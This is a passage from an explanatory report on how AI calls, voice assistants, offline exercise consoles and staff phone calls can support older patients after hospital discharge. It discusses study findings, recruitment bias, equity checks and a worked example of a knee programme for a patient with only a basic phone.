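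The team planned to recruit 385 patients but stopped at 103 because another company bought the supplier and the calls ended. Patients still in the programme received the remaining questions as an online survey, which a patient with only a basic phone could not have answered. A hospital that relies on a company's AI calls therefore needs a backup that works on the same phone, such as a list of patients for nurses to call.

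Misheard answers are another risk for Dora, the British assistant that telephones cataract patients. In the version described in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, the software gives each answer a confidence score and, if the score is too low, asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer up to twice. It can then record the symptom as inconclusive instead of absent. The developers also set the thresholds cautiously, so clinicians have to check more patients who turn out to be well.

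*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* compared Dora, an automated telephone tool for cataract follow-up, with eye specialists in a study of 225 patients at two British hospitals. Oxford University Hospitals estimates that Dora saves around £35 per patient. Most patients accepted the calls, but some worried about the lack of a "human element" if there were complications. Cataract follow-up is an easy case for a telephone tool because a few questions cover the main symptoms, whereas a physiotherapist also needs to know how a patient moves.

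### Equipment that works without home internet

Monitoring kits with built-in mobile data, like those in Copenhagen and Oxford, can send readings from a home that has no broadband, but the hospital has to pay for the data.

An exercise tool can work almost entirely without a network by analysing the video on the device. Salvia, Phadke and colleagues propose a small camera console that plugs into a television in *Interactive Vision–Based 3D Augmented Reality System for In-Home Rehabilitation in Older Adults*. Augmented reality means adding computer images to a view of the real world, in this case exercise prompts on a live picture of the patient. The console would turn the video into a moving stick figure and store only the figure.

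If the figure has 17 joints, each with three coordinates of four bytes, and the console records 30 positions a second for half an hour, then:

17 × 3 × 4 × 30 × 1,800 = 11 megabytes

This is about one-fortieth of the 450 megabytes in a video session of the same length. Thirty-six sessions over 12 weeks would produce about 400 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card that a physiotherapist could read at an appointment.

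The stick figure also hides the patient's face and living room. But the therapist could not see a grimace or a swollen ankle, and would learn about a problem only when the data arrived. Salvia and colleagues have not yet tested the console with patients, but the tablet app Rehabi already measures joint angles and uploads them later, so the basic method works.

### Fewer steps and a choice of controls

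Every step in setting up a device is another chance to fail. If a patient has a 90% chance of completing each step without help, her chance of completing all of them is:

chance of success = 0.9^(number of steps)

If a patient has a 90% chance of completing each setup step, regardless of how many she has already done, she has a 73% chance of completing three steps and a 53% chance of completing six, the number needed to set up the pillbox in Chongqing. A hospital can remove most of the steps by configuring the device before the patient gets it, so that she only has to switch it on. Sword Health did this with its tablets and had high completion rates among people in their late sixties, though it also supplied technical help and a therapist. However, someone else then has to manage passwords and updates, and a locked tablet may be no use for anything except rehabilitation.

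Software can also take over tedious work. In the trial by Ba and colleagues, patients could photograph a paper laboratory report instead of typing the values into a form, and the system read the numbers from the picture. Patients still had to use the app, however, and the analysis restricted to those who had completed at least one cholesterol questionnaire included only 243 of the 549 patients assigned to the app.

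A voice interface can help patients who find a touchscreen difficult to use. *Human interaction with a virtual assistant in preparation for in-hospital orthopedic consultation* reports that older patients with hip or knee arthritis found a conversational assistant easy to use. The researchers have not yet tested it at home.

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a voice assistant at home. Over three days, 80 older adults talked to it on a tablet in 473 sessions averaging six minutes. The team set it to wait for three seconds of silence before replying, because older people may speak more slowly and pause for longer. If the patient speaks ten times in a session, these waits add about half a minute, which is worth it to avoid interrupting them.

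The assistant used a large language model, which let it respond flexibly to what people said. But it sometimes left out required parts of a session. In a call after surgery, it could skip the question about a swollen calf. A separate program could prevent this by checking that every required question has an answer before the call ends.

Patients should be able to choose between speech, touch and keypad. Sevgi and colleagues note that calls that let patients answer by keypad or with simple spoken replies can reach people with basic phones. Pressing 1 for "yes" also avoids the errors speech recognition makes with some accents, but it doesn't work well for patients with a tremor, who may prefer to speak.

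### Exercises and screens for different bodies

A patient in her first days home may be able to exercise only in bed. Later she may be able to exercise in a chair, then standing while holding a kitchen counter. A tool can offer the same session in all three forms, as Green and colleagues' redesigned programme does. The clinician should choose the starting point, because seated exercise is safer for someone who might fall but does less to train balance. No trial has tested the redesign, so its effect on recovery is unknown.

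The size of the display matters most when the patient has to stand back from a camera. A television screen 55 centimetres tall, seen from 2.5 metres away, looks as large as a screen of this height held 40 centimetres from the eyes:

55 × 40 ÷ 250 = 8.8 centimetres

A phone at the same distance looks like a 2.4-centimetre screen. Connecting the exercise tool to a television would therefore make the picture more than three times as tall without any change to the software. But the patient would then have to exercise in the room with the television, which may be too cluttered.

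*Ethics and Equity Challenges in Telerehabilitation for Older Adults* lists small type, small icons and scroll bars among the barriers that older people report. Larger type leaves room for fewer words on each screen, so developers must cut text or add screens. Captions would help patients who cannot hear spoken corrections, if they can read them from where they stand. Both changes are cheap and widely recommended, but there is little evidence of how many more patients would use a recovery tool because of them.

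### Caregivers and technical help

A caregiver who can see a patient's exercise record can notice that she has stopped exercising and offer help. But the patient may not want the same person to read her answers about mood. Viranda and colleagues found that people were generally more comfortable with the assistant using their data than with sharing it with clinicians or caregivers, and that their views depended on the type of data. By contrast, 71% of the older adults Salvia and colleagues surveyed thought the professionals caring for a patient should have access to her exercise data.

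The two findings are compatible, since exercise results are less private than much of what people tell a voice assistant. A tool could ask for separate permission for each kind of information and each person who would see it. A patient might let her daughter see only her completed sessions, but let her physiotherapist see her pain scores as well. More choices make the set-up longer, so a member of staff should go through them with the patient before she leaves hospital.

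Technical faults call for a person who can be reached by telephone, but patients may struggle to explain what is wrong. Some of the older people studied by Sharifi and colleagues called voice commands "tongue" or described a locked phone as "power going off". The researchers tested whether a large language model could turn such questions into clearer ones:

1. The model read the original question and asked up to three follow-up questions, for example about the type of device.
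2. The researchers supplied the answers from the person's real conversation with a helper, or "I do not know" if there was none.
3. The model rewrote the question and suggested a solution.

When the team searched Google for 48 questions, 35% of the solutions were correct with the original wording and 69% with wording from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o's own solutions were also correct 69% of the time. Part of the gain from rewording probably came from information in the answers that the original questions lacked.

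The team also showed questions to 48 younger adults, who said they understood 94% of the rewritten versions and 66% of the originals. But the researchers used only rewritten questions that experts had judged correct. Of all GPT-4o's rewrites, 25% were partly correct and 6% were wrong. A helper could understand one of these and still solve the wrong problem, so helpline staff should also see the patient's original words.

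Finally, 34 older adults rated solutions that were already known to be correct. They said they could follow them in 82% of cases and might be able to in another 13%. Combining these results gives a rough estimate of how often the whole process would work:

correct and easy enough to follow = 0.69 × 0.82 = 57%

The true figure could be lower, because participants rated the instructions without trying them and all had experience with smart devices. It could be higher now, since the tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Many patients would still need a person to help. Sharifi and colleagues also suggest processing questions on the device to protect privacy, but a smaller model they ran locally did much worse, with only 13% of its rewritten questions correct.

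AI calls are not yet a proven substitute for company either. In *Wellness Calls for Older Adults Using Cloned Familiar Voices*, Noufi and Ravi (2026) tested weekly calls that imitated the voice of someone the participant knew. Loneliness did not change significantly, and the study had no control group.

### Asking patients what they need

In co-design, the people who will use a tool help decide what it should do. The work on the augmented-reality system began with interviews and focus groups with four family caregivers and 42 older adults who had had a joint replaced. Two older adults and two service providers then helped refine a survey, which 56 older adults and 89 service providers in Canada completed. The providers included exercise specialists, therapists and support workers.

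| Possible barrier to using the system | Older adults | Service providers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 55% | 54% |
| Lack of confidence in setting it up and using it | 55% | 31% |
| Lack of motivation | 46% | 23% |
| No suitable exercise equipment at home | 45% | 47% |
| Not enough space | 38% | 34% |
| Unable to exercise without supervision | 36% | 7% |
| Privacy and safety | 27% | 37% |

Older adults and providers differed most over supervision. More than a third of the older adults thought being unable to exercise unsupervised could be a barrier, but a team that consulted only professionals might have designed a system for patients to use alone. For feedback, three-quarters of the older adults preferred visual prompts during the exercise, while 71% of providers preferred a chart of results.

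Providers ranked starting the system by voice higher than older adults did, with a median rank of second compared with fifth. The paper's abstract incorrectly reports the opposite, so a developer who read only the abstract might give voice control too much priority.

The survey has a serious recruitment bias. People had to scan a QR code on a flyer and complete a 30-to-45-minute online questionnaire. Half of the older adults had a master's degree or doctorate, and 91% regularly used a smartphone. They also judged only a description and a picture, because there was no working system to try.

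To see how this kind of bias affects results, suppose 30% of smartphone users and 90% of other older people would find the system hard to set up. If 79% of older people use a smartphone, the true share is:

0.79 × 30% + 0.21 × 90% = 43%

If 91% of the people in a survey used one, the result would be 35%. Recruiting thousands more people in the same way would not correct it. In the real survey, 55% of this well-connected group lacked confidence, so the share among all patients is probably higher.

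Researchers can reduce the bias by recruiting from a hospital's discharge list and offering paper questionnaires or telephone interviews. *Digital health interventions for all?* (Krukowski, Ross et al., 2024) describes an American trial of digital weight programmes for people giving up smoking. Advertisements on gospel and rhythm-and-blues radio stations were the best way to recruit Black participants, but Black recruits' odds of going on to join the trial were about half those of other recruits (odds ratio 0.53). Research teams therefore have to check who drops out during screening as well as who first responds.

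### Safeguards in the health service

Even a well-designed tool will not suit everyone, so hospitals need to check before discharge what each patient can use. Staff could ask patients what kind of phone they have, whether it gets a signal at home and who can help them. Staff should also watch patients try the tool, as Ba and colleagues did in a short session before patients went home. A second check a few days later would catch problems caused by pain or medication. This screening is sensible, but there is little evidence yet on whether it improves recovery.

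Patients who cannot use the tool need an equally good alternative, with the same number of contacts and the same response time. A leaflet is not equivalent if patients with the app get a same-day reply about a worrying symptom while everyone else waits six weeks for an appointment.

Telephone calls from staff are the best-tested option. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* reports strong evidence from a quasi-randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by a method that is not fully random. These calls take more staff time than automated ones, but a nurse can notice confusion or breathlessness that a fixed set of questions would miss.

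Hospitals should also compare uptake and recovery between groups. Krukowski and colleagues recommend that researchers do this at every stage, from recruitment to the final results, and set diversity targets in advance. However, Veras, Sigouin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Review of Ethical and Equity Dimensions in Telerehabilitation*, examined 67 reviews and found that they reported inconsistently on matters such as income, privacy and harm.

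A single hospital can spot unequal uptake fairly quickly. Suppose it treats 300 better-off patients and 100 poorer ones in a year, and 40% of the first group and 20% of the second use the tool. The margin of error for the 20-point gap is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 300 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 9.6 points

The gap is clearly real. A difference in recovery is harder to detect. If scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, the margin for the difference between the groups is:

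1.96 × 20 × √(1 ÷ 300 + 1 ÷ 100) = 4.5 points

The hospital could easily miss a 3-point gap in recovery, so it would need to combine several years of data or work with other hospitals. It should not wait for those results before helping the patients who are missing out.

Krukowski and colleagues also recommend that researchers supply equipment free to participants who lack it, as the ATLAS trial in Singapore does.

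### A knee programme for a basic phone

Suppose the 78-year-old woman with the new knee has a basic mobile phone and no home internet. She cannot run the exercise app, but she can still get many of its functions in another form.

| Function of the app | Version for a basic phone | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the exercises | Practice with a physiotherapist before discharge, then a large-print sheet with pictures | Most of it, without moving pictures |
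| Reminders | Text message or automated call | All of it |
| Counting repetitions | She marks the sheet and gives the total by phone | Most of it, if she keeps a record |
| Measuring the knee angle | A physiotherapist measures it at appointments | Occasional measurements |
| Correcting her movements | A physiotherapist corrects them at appointments | Nothing between appointments |
| Results on the therapist's dashboard | The call system enters her answers | Everything except daily angles |
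| Changing the programme | The therapist telephones and posts a new sheet | All of it, with a delay |

The hospital could add automated questions about pain, fever and swelling, which the patient would answer by speech or keypad. If she reports a hot, swollen calf, the system should transfer her to a nurse immediately. In the Sydney trial, staff responded to worrying answers within 24 to 48 hours, which would be too slow for a possible blood clot.

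Suppose the system calls her six times in the first two weeks and then weekly until week 12, for a total of 16 calls. If half of all attempts connect, as in the Chinese heart trial, and the system tries each call up to three times, then:

calls that never connect = 16 × 0.5³ = 2

A nurse would have to make those two calls, which at ten minutes each would take 20 minutes over the programme. The real total would probably be higher, because someone who misses one call is more likely to miss the next, and some calls will connect but end early.

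The biggest loss is feedback while she exercises. If she has a television, the hospital could restore it by lending her a camera console that works offline, and her physiotherapist could collect the results at appointments. She would still need the automated calls, because an offline console cannot alert anyone if she becomes ill.
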